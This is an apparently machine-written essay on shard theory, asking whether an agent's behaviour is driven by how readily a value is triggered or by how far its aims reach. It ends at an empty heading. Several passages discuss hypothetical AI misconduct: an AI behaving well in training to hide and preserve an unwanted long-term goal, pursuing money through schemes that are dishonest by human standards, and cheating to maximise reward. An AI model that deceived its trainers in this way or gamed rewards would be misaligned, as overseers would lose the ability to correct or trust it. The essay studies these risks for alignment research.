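# What gives a value control over behaviour: how readily it is triggered or how far its aims reach

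## What a triggered value is and what a far-reaching value is

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how a learning agent, whether a person or an AI system, acquires values and how those values affect its behaviour. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), set it out in their 2022 essay *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. They describe a value as a learned influence on decisions that operates only when something in the agent's current thoughts or perceptions triggers it. For example, a weakness for doughnuts affects someone's decisions when they are outside a bakery or a colleague mentions breakfast, but it doesn't steer them towards doughnuts all day.

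If a value has to be active before it can affect anything, a value about something close at hand may determine more of an agent's decisions than one about distant, large-scale outcomes, because it may be active far more often. This makes it less obvious that values about distant outcomes will dominate an agent's behaviour as it gets better at planning, which is what many writers on AI risk expect.

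The theory is informal, and its proponents have been modest about it. In *Shard Theory*, an early overview of the research programme, Udell (2022) said that on priors the attempt would probably not pan out. Opinion has since been mixed. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* is an online discussion from March 2026 (a chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers). One contributor thought the theory described fairly well how people usually work and how current language models make decisions, but also thought it was dangerously incomplete and that more intelligent and reflective systems might well outgrow it.

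### How a value forms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the basic cycle. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, then observes the next state and receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The difficulty is working out which actions those were, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as the gap between action and reward grows. In most games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, the only reward comes at the end (+1, 0 or −1), and the learning algorithm has to pass it back to the earlier positions.

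Pope and Turner treat the human brain as a learner of this kind. They assume that the cortex starts out more or less random, that hard-wired circuits elsewhere in the brain supply the reward, and that the brain also learns by predicting its own sensory input. Their main example is a baby with a pouch of juice.

At first the baby waves its arms about and, by luck, gets some juice into its mouth. The sugar activates the reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that ran just beforehand, including whichever ones linked the sight of the pouch to the movement of the arm. The brain may do this very crudely. Udell guesses that it strengthens everything that ran during the last 30 seconds and was not already running before that. Such a rule would also strengthen some irrelevant twitches, but they would not keep gaining strength because they do not reliably precede reward.

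After some repetition, the baby develops a reflex to grab the pouch when it is in front of them. The reflex is useless if the pouch is behind the baby, but one day the baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. This reinforces the turning as well as the grabbing. Computations link up in this way into chains that respond to more situations than any single link did.

Meanwhile the baby has been building a world model, a learned picture of what is where and what leads to what. Once the juice computations can use that model, the baby can go after an unseen pouch because the model places one behind the baby. By this stage the baby pursues juice as its world model represents it, and no longer just a certain pattern of colour in the middle of its visual field. Pope and Turner call the whole collection of juice computations a juice-shard. A shard is a set of learned computations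 that grew out of similar past rewards and that affects decisions when something triggers it.

Credit assignment can strengthen thoughts as readily as movements. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gave a social example in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), its notice of the essay. A friend's smile sets off the reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Many such episodes produce an influence that people would ordinarily call valuing friendship. Few people would list doughnuts among their values, so Pope and Turner prefer to speak of a "donut shard". But in the wide sense relevant to the dispute, a taste for doughnuts and a concern for the twenty-fifth century are both values, because both are learned influences on what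 a person decides.

### Bids and the planner

A grown child has many values, which together have to produce one course of action. The planner is the part of the agent that considers possible plans and chooses one. When the juice-shard is active, it pushes the planner towards plans in which the world model predicts juice, and perhaps away from plans without any. Pope and Turner call this push a bid, though a simple shard has no bidding strategy. It pushes in whatever way has led to juice in the past, for instance by bringing up a memory of drinking juice at a moment when such memories have tended to change the plan.

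*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more familiar kind of planner, an AI agent called PlaNet. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the result of each with a learned model of its environment, and uses a learned reward model to estimate how much reward each would bring. The same reward model scores every plan on every occasion. In shard theory, plans are scored by whichever values are active at the time, so the same agent with the same options can choose differently when different values are active.

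Pope and Turner do not specify how the planner combines bids or how much weight each one gets. Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, offers one concrete version for neural networks, without claiming to know whether it is true. Each active shard contributes to the log probabilities of the actions it favours, the network adds up the contributions, and the totals determine how likely each action is. If we split each contribution into two factors (a refinement that is not Lang's), the rule looks like this:

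$$P(x \mid c) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i a_i(c)\, q_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is an action, $c$ is the agent's mental context, $a_i(c)$ is how strongly value $i$ is active in that context, and $q_i(x)$ is how much value $i$ favours that action.

Suppose a child can reach for juice or for a toy. The juice value favours juice by 2 and the toy value favours the toy by 1. With both values fully active ($a = 1$), the child reaches for the juice about 73% of the time. If the juice value's activation falls to one half, this drops to 50%. If the child has forgotten the juice, so that the activation is 0, it drops to about 27%, even though the child likes juice equally in all three cases.

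Other ways of combining bids would give other results. Stephan Guyenet's *The Hungry Brain* (2017) describes how a lamprey, a primitive fish, selects its behaviour. Separate brain regions send bids for fleeing, mating or tracking prey to a structure called the striatum, which lets through only the strongest. Under that rule a weaker bid has no effect, whereas under Lang's rule it always shifts the odds a little. The choice of rule matters a good deal for how a value that is often but only faintly active influences behaviour, and shard theory does not currently settle which rule is closer to the truth.

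### What counts as context

In shard theory, a trigger is a feature of the mental context that makes a value active. The mental context of a computation is everything that feeds into it at a given moment, including thoughts and memories as well as perceptions. If "context" is read as surroundings, as the word naturally suggests, shard theory sounds like a theory of reflexes.

Whether a value is triggered depends on what reaches its computations. A pouch of juice in full view of a child absorbed in a game may not reach the child's juice computations, while the word "picnic" may. Two people in the same room can therefore have quite different values active, and an observer who could see only the room couldn't tell which. Predictions can also be triggers. Lang notes that once an agent has a world model, the context that activates a shard may include forecasts of how the world would change if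 the agent took a certain action. So thinking about the distant future can be enough to activate a value about it.

A similar view appears outside shard theory. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models behaviour with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. It treats them as a set of activations that the context triggers, where the context includes both the immediate situation and the agent's long-term memory.

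So wide a definition risks making the central claim empty, because if anything can be a trigger, then any value that affected a decision must have had one. The claim gets its content from the further assertion that triggers are scarce, so that most values are inactive most of the time. Lang states this as a separate thesis, says he has no opinion on it, and recommends looking inside trained networks to find out. For people, there is a specific reason to doubt it. The 2024 review *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* finds that the emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local than the juice story suggests. If so, some human values may respond to a wide range of situations from early on, without having to be linked to them one by one.

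### Four quantities that come apart

Activation strength is how strongly a value is active in a given mental context, so it can change from moment to moment. A person's concern for their health may be intense in a doctor's waiting room and almost absent at a wedding.

Breadth of activation is the range of situations in which a value is triggered at all. A value can be broad but weak, like a mild preference for quiet that is triggered nearly everywhere, or narrow but strong, like a city dweller's phobia of snakes.

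A value's target scope is how far the outcomes it aims at extend in time, in space and in the number of individuals affected. A far-reaching value, such as the wish that humanity should still be flourishing in a thousand years, has a wide target scope. A near value, such as the wish to get warm, has a target that is close and soon reached.

The literature often fails to distinguish breadth of activation from target scope. Ngo and colleagues use "broadly-scoped" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. Timeframe and scale concern target scope, while the range of tasks and the unfamiliar situations concern where the goal operates, which is breadth of activation. Combining them is harmless for their purposes, since they worry about an agent with all of these properties. But anyone who reasons from "this goal is broadly scoped" to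 "this goal will govern most of what the agent does" may be relying on breadth of activation after arguing only for wide target scope. In the formula above, scope affects which actions a value favours but does not by itself make the value active, so an argument from wide scope to control needs a further step.

A value's control over behaviour is the difference it makes to what the agent does, which can be found by comparing the agent with the same agent without that value. People disagree about how to measure that difference, since a taste for doughnuts might determine three hundred small purchases a year while a political conviction determines one choice of career.

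Breadth and scope can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad triggers** | Physical comfort: it affects how one sits, what one wears, which route one walks and when one stops work | A life's cause: a campaigner against malaria finds that news, conversations, money and free evenings all bring it to mind |
| **Narrow triggers** | A doughnut: it matters in front of the bakery and hardly anywhere else | Concern for future generations that a person feels only when reading about them |

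The person in the bottom right-hand cell is not a hypocrite. Their concern may be sincere and strong while they are reading the book, and may even lead them to donate, but it plays no part in the rest of their week. This contextual altruist's concern is as far-reaching as the campaigner's, but the two live quite differently.

Values may not be spread evenly across the four cells. Reward for work on a distant outcome comes late or never, and credit assignment does badly over long delays. One might therefore expect far-reaching values to start out with few triggers, and to get those few from more immediate rewards, like the approval of friends who share the cause. But they may not stay that way, because some values may be agentic, meaning that they lead the agent to pursue their targets strategically across many situations.

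Most people hold values from more than one cell, and these values conflict. The malaria campaigner gets home tired, with the sofa in front of her and a grant application due at midnight. The lives at stake are thousands of miles away and mostly some years off, but she has thought about them every day for a decade. When a near value and a far-reaching value compete like this, does the outcome depend on how strongly each is active at that moment, how wide a range of situations triggers it, or how far its target extends?

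## The case that far-reaching values come to control behaviour

One answer is that it depends on how well the campaigner can plan. She will choose the sofa if she can't think past bedtime. But if she can see how the application leads to a grant, the grant to mosquito nets and the nets to fewer deaths, she has much more reason to work on it than to stay on the sofa. On this view, far-reaching values gain more control as planning capacity grows, and a very good planner would organise most of its life around them.

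The argument has four premises: that better planning lets an agent foresee and arrange more distant results, that this helps far-reaching values much more than short-range ones, that nearly every decision affects distant outcomes, and that training on long tasks rewards such planning. Its defenders usually argue for one or two of these at a time.

### Why better planning helps distant aims most

The first premise is close to a definition, since planning capacity is how many steps ahead, and how accurately, an agent can foresee and arrange the results of its actions. A chess beginner sees that a bishop can take a pawn, while a master gives up the pawn for an endgame thirty moves away. The second, more interesting premise is that extra capacity does not benefit all values equally.

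Suppose an agent can plan $d$ steps ahead and a value's target lies $h$ steps away. In the simplest model, each step of the route that the agent can plan is worth one unit to that value, and planning past the target is worth nothing:

$$B(d,h) = \min(d,h)$$

Getting warm might take three steps (find a jumper, put it on, shut the window), and ending malaria a thousand.

| Planning depth $d$ | Benefit for getting warm ($h = 3$) | Benefit for ending malaria ($h = 1{,}000$) |
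|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

Planning more than three steps ahead doesn't help the agent get warm, but each further step adds another unit of benefit for malaria, up to a thousand. If the agent cares more about warmth, malaria overtakes it later, but still overtakes it. For example, if each unit of warmth matters ten times as much, the benefit for warmth levels off at 30, so malaria overtakes it once the agent can plan more than 30 steps ahead.

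This model flatters far-reaching values by assuming that the agent can plan step 900 as reliably as step 2. Suppose instead that the agent predicts each step correctly with probability $p$ and that one mistake ruins everything after it. The benefit becomes

$$B(d,h,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{\min(d,h)} p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$, even an endless plan is worth no more than 9 units. Warmth is worth about 2.4 units, or 24 after multiplying by ten, so malaria never overtakes it. With $p = 0.99$, the limit rises to 99 units, and malaria overtakes warmth at 36 steps. The argument therefore holds only if accuracy improves along with depth, because looking further ahead without predicting any better adds little weight to an agent's distant aims.

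Real agents don't have to fix the whole plan in advance, though. The discussion under Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) includes an earlier comment by Soares, an AI safety researcher, that the world is so large and chaotic that a full plan would be too big to write down. He gives the example of a biologist, whose plan would need a branch for every way each experiment might turn out. An agent that checks the results and replans can recover from mistakes, so errors need not compound as they do in the second formula, but it has to keep aiming at the same target each time it replans.

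This position concerns how far a value's aims reach, so it applies to selfish values as well as noble ones. Wanting to be warm tonight is a near value, but wanting to be warm every winter until you die has a target that extends over decades. Better planning helps with that too, through insulation, savings or a move to a warmer country.

### A stake in almost every decision

A value bears on a decision when the options differ in how well they serve it. The wish to be warm bears on what to wear but not on which bank to use. The malaria campaigner's cause bears on almost every decision she makes, at least slightly. A coffee costs money that could buy nets, an evening of television takes time she could spend campaigning, and crossing the road carelessly might end her work.

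Ngo and colleagues discuss the general form of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which they credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that certain subgoals, such as surviving, getting resources, persuading others to cooperate and preserving one's present goals, help with almost any final goal. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but note that a coffee-fetching machine needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. A far-reaching value makes survival and resources useful on a much larger scale and more or less permanently.

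The thesis has some mathematical support. In 2021, before his work on shard theory, Turner and several colleagues defined the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. This is roughly how well placed an agent in that state is to get whatever it might turn out to want. They proved that in a wide class of environments, the optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states with high power. Later work extended the result to some policies that fall short of optimal. But an optimal policy already plans perfectly for a single reward function, so the theorem doesn't settle which goal planning will serve in an agent that has many.

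A far-reaching value may have a stake in every decision, but that stake may be tiny. The £3 spent on a coffee would do almost nothing against malaria, and an ordinary liking for coffee easily outweighs that benefit. The best reply is that small stakes add up when they favour the same choice. A daily £3 coffee costs about £44,000 over forty years, and an agent that settles the matter once, as a policy, weighs that whole sum. Seeing the decision this way takes long-range planning, so better planners will find that their far-reaching values have larger stakes as well as more of them.

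### What training on long tasks rewards

Developers want AI systems that can carry out long projects, so they have a reason to reward success at such projects. Soares argues that this ability comes with something that looks like desire. As he uses the phrase, an AI system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

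Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched targets after each obstacle would seldom finish anything, so a system that does finish has probably kept returning to the same target. Soares considers this connection almost tautological, and he labels his post as vague. He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans acquired a liking for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control.

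If Soares is right, training on long tasks strengthens whatever keeps an agent directed at a target through interruptions, which replanning requires. It is less clear that the agent must care about anything distant. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a system may be equally good at working out which action would produce the most X and which would produce the most Y. People could then change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk assume that they cannot, and Christiano thought Soares's argument switched between two senses of "want".

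Other readers questioned whether the want had to be long-term. One agreed that there must be some want, but pointed out that corporations achieve long-term goals without every part of them wanting those goals. A firm can finish a ten-year project with staff who mostly care about this month's pay. Another observed that a chess program plans very well but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

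Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more detailed example of long plans without long-range values in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. They ask an AI for the next step, reward it immediately if the step looks good, and repeat. The AI cares only about each immediate reward. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, and the AI cannot seize control of the rewards, the steps may add up to a successful year-long plan. Carlsmith thinks people may well train AI systems to have long-term goals anyway, because it could be a more efficient way to get long-term results. His example still weakens the fourth premise, because training on long tasks will produce long-range planning if it succeeds, but far-reaching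 values are only one of the things that might drive that planning.

### How goals could outgrow their training

Ngo and colleagues think far-reaching goals are most likely to arise when an AI system extends what it learned in training to new situations. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. They suggest that a more advanced system might extend a goal in the same way to longer tasks and more ambitious behaviour. People seem to do this too. We grow up seeking approval from those around us, and some of us end up seeking it from strangers or from posterity. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that a goal without restrictions may be simpler to represent. "Follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and training may favour simpler goals.

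The French example supports this argument less than it seems to, because it shows breadth of activation, and an instruction in French is no more distant than one in English. Cases in which networks solved longer versions of a task than those they were trained on come closer, but being able to do a longer task is still different from caring about a more distant result.

Carlsmith treats the time question more directly, because he asks whether an AI system might behave well in training to gain power afterwards, which would require goals that reach past the training episode. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly penalises the system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, nothing that happens more than six months after an action can affect the training. But a system rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might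 still learn to want gold coins over all time, if that goal leads to equally good results during the ten minutes.

Carlsmith sees one basic reason to expect far-reaching goals: goals do not come with time limits by default. An AI given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, whether or not that happens within the five minutes. But training does not directly encourage such goals, and it penalises them whenever they interfere with the task. An AI that spent its five minutes writing an open letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century would score nothing. Developers can also test for such goals by offering the AI a choice between coins now and more coins later, then training it against choosing the later coins. This works less well once the AI understands its situation, because it may then turn down the later coins to hide what it wants.

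Longer episodes make only a limited difference to this reasoning. Training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on an AI to care about the year five trillion. Carlsmith suspects that it makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because an AI used to thinking about long-term consequences has more of the habits such a goal would need. But he calls part of this intuition hazy and says he cannot justify it.

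Carlsmith also suggests that an AI might begin with a jumble of impulses in favour of gold coins, reflect on them, and conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible for ever. Some people have come to care about the very distant future in roughly this way. He is wary of relying on the comparison, because many people never reflect so systematically and many who do still choose short-term goals.

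### Which goals form and which goals win

Nearly all of this concerns which goals form. Ngo and colleagues' main rule of thumb is that AI systems will tend to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. This predicts what an agent will care about, but not what happens when two of those things conflict. They accept that an agent may learn several goals that interact in complex ways, like competing human drives.

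They do offer an example of how one value might win out over another. Imagine an AI that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and that can think of many ways to make money. Its idea of honesty will differ slightly from ours. Some of its schemes will probably count as honest by its standards but dishonest by ours, so it can pursue money in ways we would object to without openly overriding its own value of honesty. This seems plausible, but the example assumes that the AI is already searching hard for ways to make money. If it searched just as hard for ways its schemes might mislead people, the result could be different.

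The argument about survival in training has the same gap, because it works only if a far-reaching goal already controls the AI's actions during training. An AI with a long-range goal that its developers would not want might behave well during training so that training leaves the goal alone. An AI with a short-range version of the same goal would act on it at once, receive low reward and be changed. Far-reaching goals might therefore last where short-range ones do not.

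### From having more to gain to directing the planner

The benefit $\min(d,h)$ is what a value would gain if the planner used its full depth for it. But planning takes time and effort, and an agent that can plan a thousand steps ahead does not do so when deciding what to have for dinner. If the search stops after three steps, malaria and warmth both get a benefit of 3. Something has to determine how far the planner looks and which consequences it traces. The first three premises show that a far-reaching value would gain most from a long search directed at its target, but not that the agent will carry one out.

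The size of the gap depends on how the agent works inside. In what Carlsmith calls the "clean" picture, an agent consists of a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Any goal in the slot would control behaviour, regardless of how much it gains from planning, though a near goal would leave most of the engine's capacity idle. In the "messy" picture, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of locally activated heuristics, impulses and desires, and there may be no separate engine that any one value could control. Carlsmith suspects that people fall somewhere in between. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also take a biscuit because we happened to walk past the jar.

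A reader of Soares's post similarly distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one. A person can decide to pursue an arbitrary goal for as long as it is useful without devoting their whole life to it. Long-range planning would then be a tool that serves many values in turn, including those with near aims.

If an agent compared all its values at every decision and chose whatever did best by them overall, a value with more at stake would count for more, and better planning would shift control towards distant aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Ngo and colleagues cite, argues that increasingly intelligent agents should come to resemble this ideal, and that goals of restricted scope don't fit it. His example is an agent that is almost sure it has achieved its goal but still makes ever larger plans to remove the remaining doubt. But his argument depends on the agent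 weighing everything it cares about each time it acts, whereas according to shard theory a value has to be triggered before it counts at all.

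## The objection that a value steers only when it is triggered

A daily coffee may cost the malaria campaigner £44,000 over forty years, but that sum affects her choice only if she thinks of it, and on most mornings she doesn't. She is cold and late, and she can smell the coffee. Her concern about malaria is inactive, so it does not push her planner towards walking past. Better planning would let her estimate more precisely how many nets the money could buy, but it would not prompt her to make the estimate.

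Shard theory offers the material for a general argument of this kind:

1. A value that is not active makes no bid.
2. A value is most strongly active in situations like those in which it led to reward.
3. Most rewards come in near, concrete situations.
4. The distance and size of a value's target do not themselves strengthen its bid.

If all four claims are true, near values may determine most of an agent's decisions, however much those decisions affect what its far-reaching values aim at. Pope and Turner state the first two claims more or less outright, and their examples depend on the third. The fourth is an inference from how they describe shards. They use these ideas mainly to explain how people behave, and those explanations are much more developed than any prediction about how far ahead an AI system will aim.

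### A trigger written out in full

Turner's most exact description of a trigger comes from a later essay, in which he imagines someone who values candy. He breaks the candy shard into parts and gives each part an explicit condition:

| Condition | What happens when it holds |
|---|---|
| The object in the centre of vision looks like candy | Grab it |
| Hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6, and the plan taking shape suggests that candy is obtainable | Tell the planner to make getting candy a subgoal |
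| The person hears the word "candy" and hunger is above 20 | Salivate |

The numbers have no units and only illustrate the idea. On Turner's account, a real candy value would have a few thousand such parts, shaped by tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime.

The middle row matters most here. Its condition covers the state of the body and a half-formed plan as well as the surroundings, so the same person in the same sweet shop may go after candy on Monday and ignore it on Tuesday. This part also uses the planner only once the condition holds, so it would not help someone with a hunger of 40 plan for candy, however well that person can plan. None of the three conditions depends on the amount of candy. A lorry-load arriving next year meets them no better than a single piece on the table, and in most respects worse.

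Turner wrote this for a different purpose, to show that a value can be real without being perfect. If we delete the salivation rule, or lower one of the hunger thresholds a little, the person still values candy in the ordinary sense. But he also lists what determines whether candy stays a big part of someone's life, including how strong and broad the triggers are and how often the person meets them. Someone who is never in a situation that activates the shard will not eat much candy.

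So the claim that an inactive value makes no bid is close to a definition, and there is little point in disputing it. But it doesn't follow that an inactive value has no influence, because a bid can have effects long after the value behind it has become inactive. If the campaigner once set up a monthly donation while thinking about malaria, the bank goes on paying for nets while she stands in the queue thinking about coffee, even though her concern about malaria makes no bid there.

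### Children, birds and electric shocks

Pope and Turner's main example of a value that depends on context is altruism. They use the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment, in which you find a small child drowning in a pond and can easily save the child, but only by ruining an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would probably wade in, but few of them give the price of the shoes to save a child in another country. The online article *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* treats this as part of a wider pattern, in which people feel more responsible for those close to them, such as family, friends and compatriots.

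According to Pope and Turner, the pattern comes from the situations in which people were rewarded for helping. For example, someone comforts a lost child at a fair and is rewarded by the child's smile. Nearly all such episodes happen face to face. The resulting shard is therefore most active when the person can see a child in trouble, less active when they only know of such a child, and weaker still when they think of people suffering somewhere.

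Pope and Turner offer a similar explanation for scope insensitivity, in which people's willingness to help grows much more slowly than the number who need help. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Pope and Turner doubt that the cause is an inability to multiply. They suggest that altruism is most active in one-to-one encounters, because people have found it rewarding there, and that nothing in this history would make its influence grow in proportion to the number in need.

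Their third case is Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. In the best-known version, 26 out of 40 went to the last switch, marked 450 volts. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Pope and Turner think that people learn to obey in the presence of parents and teachers, so that an authority figure and an official-looking procedure strongly activate the values behind obedience. They do not claim that shard theory could have predicted the rate in advance.

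These cases support different parts of the argument. Milgram's volunteers had two near values in conflict, obeying the man in the room and not hurting the man next door. The results show how much the surroundings can change which value people act on, but they are not evidence about whether a wide target scope helps. The bird study is more direct evidence about scope, because the number of birds at stake rose a hundredfold and the sums people offered hardly changed.

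The pond case has several rival explanations. One is that a passer-by at a pond is usually the only person who can help, can see exactly what to do, and will know within a minute whether it worked, while a donor has none of these advantages. Another is that our ancestors could help only people nearby, so evolution gave us feelings suited to that. Pope and Turner reject this because they doubt that genes could pick out a concept like "distant stranger" in a brain that learns its concepts from experience. One reader objected that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases and political attitudes. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, and presumably no gene encodes mathematics. His reply seems fair, but it doesn't rule out either explanation.

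### What counts as a similar situation

All three examples are also weak evidence because the behaviour was well known before the theory was proposed. Most people's lives contain so many rewards that one can usually find some that fit. The claim that a value is most active in situations like the ones that rewarded it is therefore still a conjecture, but it could be tested. If it is right, someone who grew up writing to a sponsored child abroad, and who treasured the replies, should treat near and distant children more alike than someone who only ever helped in person.

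The conjecture also depends heavily on what "similar" means. Two situations that look alike to an observer may differ inside the agent, and vice versa. InstructGPT's trained tendency to follow English instructions carried over to French ones, which share few words with most of its training text. Presumably the network represented the two languages similarly in the ways that mattered for following instructions.

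Defenders of far-reaching values can reply that a value's triggers may broaden as an agent's world model improves. The agent may come to represent a drowning child nearby and a feverish child abroad as two cases of a child who will die without help. If the altruism shard responds to that representation, its triggers will have broadened without the agent ever being rewarded for helping at a distance. Some people seem to change in this way after reading Singer. Many others understand his argument, agree with it and carry on as before, so abstract understanding isn't always enough. Shard theory would need to predict which of these outcomes to expect from a more capable AI system, but it doesn't yet do so.

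### When the reward comes at the end of a long task

We can reasonably assume that a baby's rewards come in near, concrete situations, since sugar and smiles arrive within seconds of the behaviour that led to them. The assumption is weaker for AI agents in 2026, because developers increasingly reward them for completing long tasks.

The paper *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual setup for language models that learn from checkable results. The reward comes only at the end of each episode, and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, is typically 1. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away would have about 5% of its full weight ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). With a factor of 1, it keeps its full weight, so discounting does not favour quick results.

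Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a language model this way to work at a Linux command line, where it could make more than 300 tool calls on one task. A typical task is to search hundreds of saved versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, repair the fault and prove that the repair works. A checking program tests the final result, and a second network, called a critic, then assigns credit to the steps that led to it. On 89 tasks that the model had not trained on, its success rate rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. A reward at the end of a task can evidently shape what an agent does hundreds of steps earlier.

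The team did not succeed at first. Their first reward was pass or fail, and the model never did better than it had before reinforcement learning. They then scored each attempt by the number of separate checks it passed. Other developers have also tried more informative rewards. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to plan trips under many constraints. They found that smaller models benefited from staged rewards, while larger ones learned efficiently from simpler dense rewards, which carry more information than pass or fail. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an agent whose developers added a second kind of reward to the one for complete success, partly because the effects of an early wrong tool call may appear only many turns later.

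The command-line agent still receives its score at the end, however finely the checking program divides it. A defender of the objection therefore can't treat all this partial credit as a return of the near rewards, at least for that agent. The partial credit does show that agents learn poorly from distant success alone, and that developers have to break it into achievements that an agent can reach before it has mastered the whole.

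These tasks are also limited in length. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers will not run reinforcement learning over year-long stretches, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". By default, he expects a badly trained system to learn to score as high as it can within that time, cheating if necessary. He thinks the habit could plausibly extend to much longer-term aims, but doesn't think we should predict that it will.

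For shard theory, even a month-long task is a concrete situation, with an instruction, a set of tools and something that will check the result. An agent that has earned reward only in such situations might acquire a value whose target lies at the end of the task but whose triggers all depend on having a task. That value could be active at every step during the month and inactive afterwards. So training on long tasks undermines the assumption that rewards come soon much more than the assumption that they come in particular kinds of situation.

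### Whether the stakes enter the bid

The remaining claim is that a value's bid does not depend on how much is at stake. Turner's candy shard fits this claim, since its conditions don't include amounts. He also says that a value is only a collection of influences on decisions, so it need not contain a numerical rating of outcomes that an agent could maximise. But bids could vary with the predicted outcome without the agent maximising anything. For example, a person may walk further for a box of chocolates than for a single chocolate.

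Turner's sketch of a planning agent also supports this. The agent cares about diamonds and starts from a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the consequences of that plan, and the diamond shard evaluates them. The agent then thinks of five possible changes, keeps the first one that leads to more predicted diamonds, and repeats. Because the evaluation depends directly on predicted consequences, a plan could win by yielding more diamonds next year. Turner warns that the sketch leaves a lot out. It contains only one shard, so it doesn't show how strongly the diamond shard would bid against a rival.

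In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment research, Pope said that values influence both which plans a person thinks of and how the person then ranks them. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks at once of firefighters carrying her to safety. They are unlikely to think of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. Once they have thought of several plans, they can compare them and pick the best.

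The claim that stakes don't count is much more plausible for the first process than for the second. In the coffee queue, the campaigner never thinks of the plan to save £44,000, however many lives it might save. If a friend mentions the sum, she can weigh those lives against coffee. Experiments on moral judgement suggest that comparing options like this makes a difference. Participants considered policies of knowingly harming a resource to prevent greater harm to it. Their moral rules affected how far they approved of a policy when they judged it by itself, but when they judged both options together, the total amount of harm affected their approval instead.

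Engineers can also build an agent to compare the distant results of its options before it acts. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) studies language models that call software tools in long sequences. At many points where the model could choose between tools, the one it preferred was not the one that more often led to success from the same position. The paper therefore trains another model to estimate how far each possible next call would support success at the whole task, and the agent compares these estimates before acting. The distant result then directly affects the immediate choice. That result is only success at the current task, so the design is not evidence that a concern for the far future would be treated the same way. But it does show that no general law prevents the stakes from influencing the immediate choice.

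How much this matters depends on how steeply bids rise with the stakes. Suppose a near value is fully active and bids with a strength of 1, and that $n$ times as much is at stake for a far-reaching value. If that value bids with strength $f(n)$ when fully active, and its bid shrinks in proportion to its activation, it needs an activation of $1/f(n)$ to draw level:

| How much more is at stake ($n$) | Bid proportional to the stakes, $f(n) = n$ | Bid grows with their logarithm, $f(n) = 1 + \log_{10} n$ | Bid ignores the stakes, $f(n) = 1$ |
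|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 14% | 100% |

People's bids plainly aren't proportional to the stakes. If they were, the faintest thought of malaria would be enough to stop the campaigner buying coffee whenever the stakes were large. The answers about birds suggest that people fall somewhere between the logarithmic column and the last one. Even under the logarithmic rule, a far-reaching value has to be noticeably active to win. An AI system could fall anywhere in the table. In every column, a value with zero activation loses, because zero times any stake is zero.

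### The weights that shard theory leaves out

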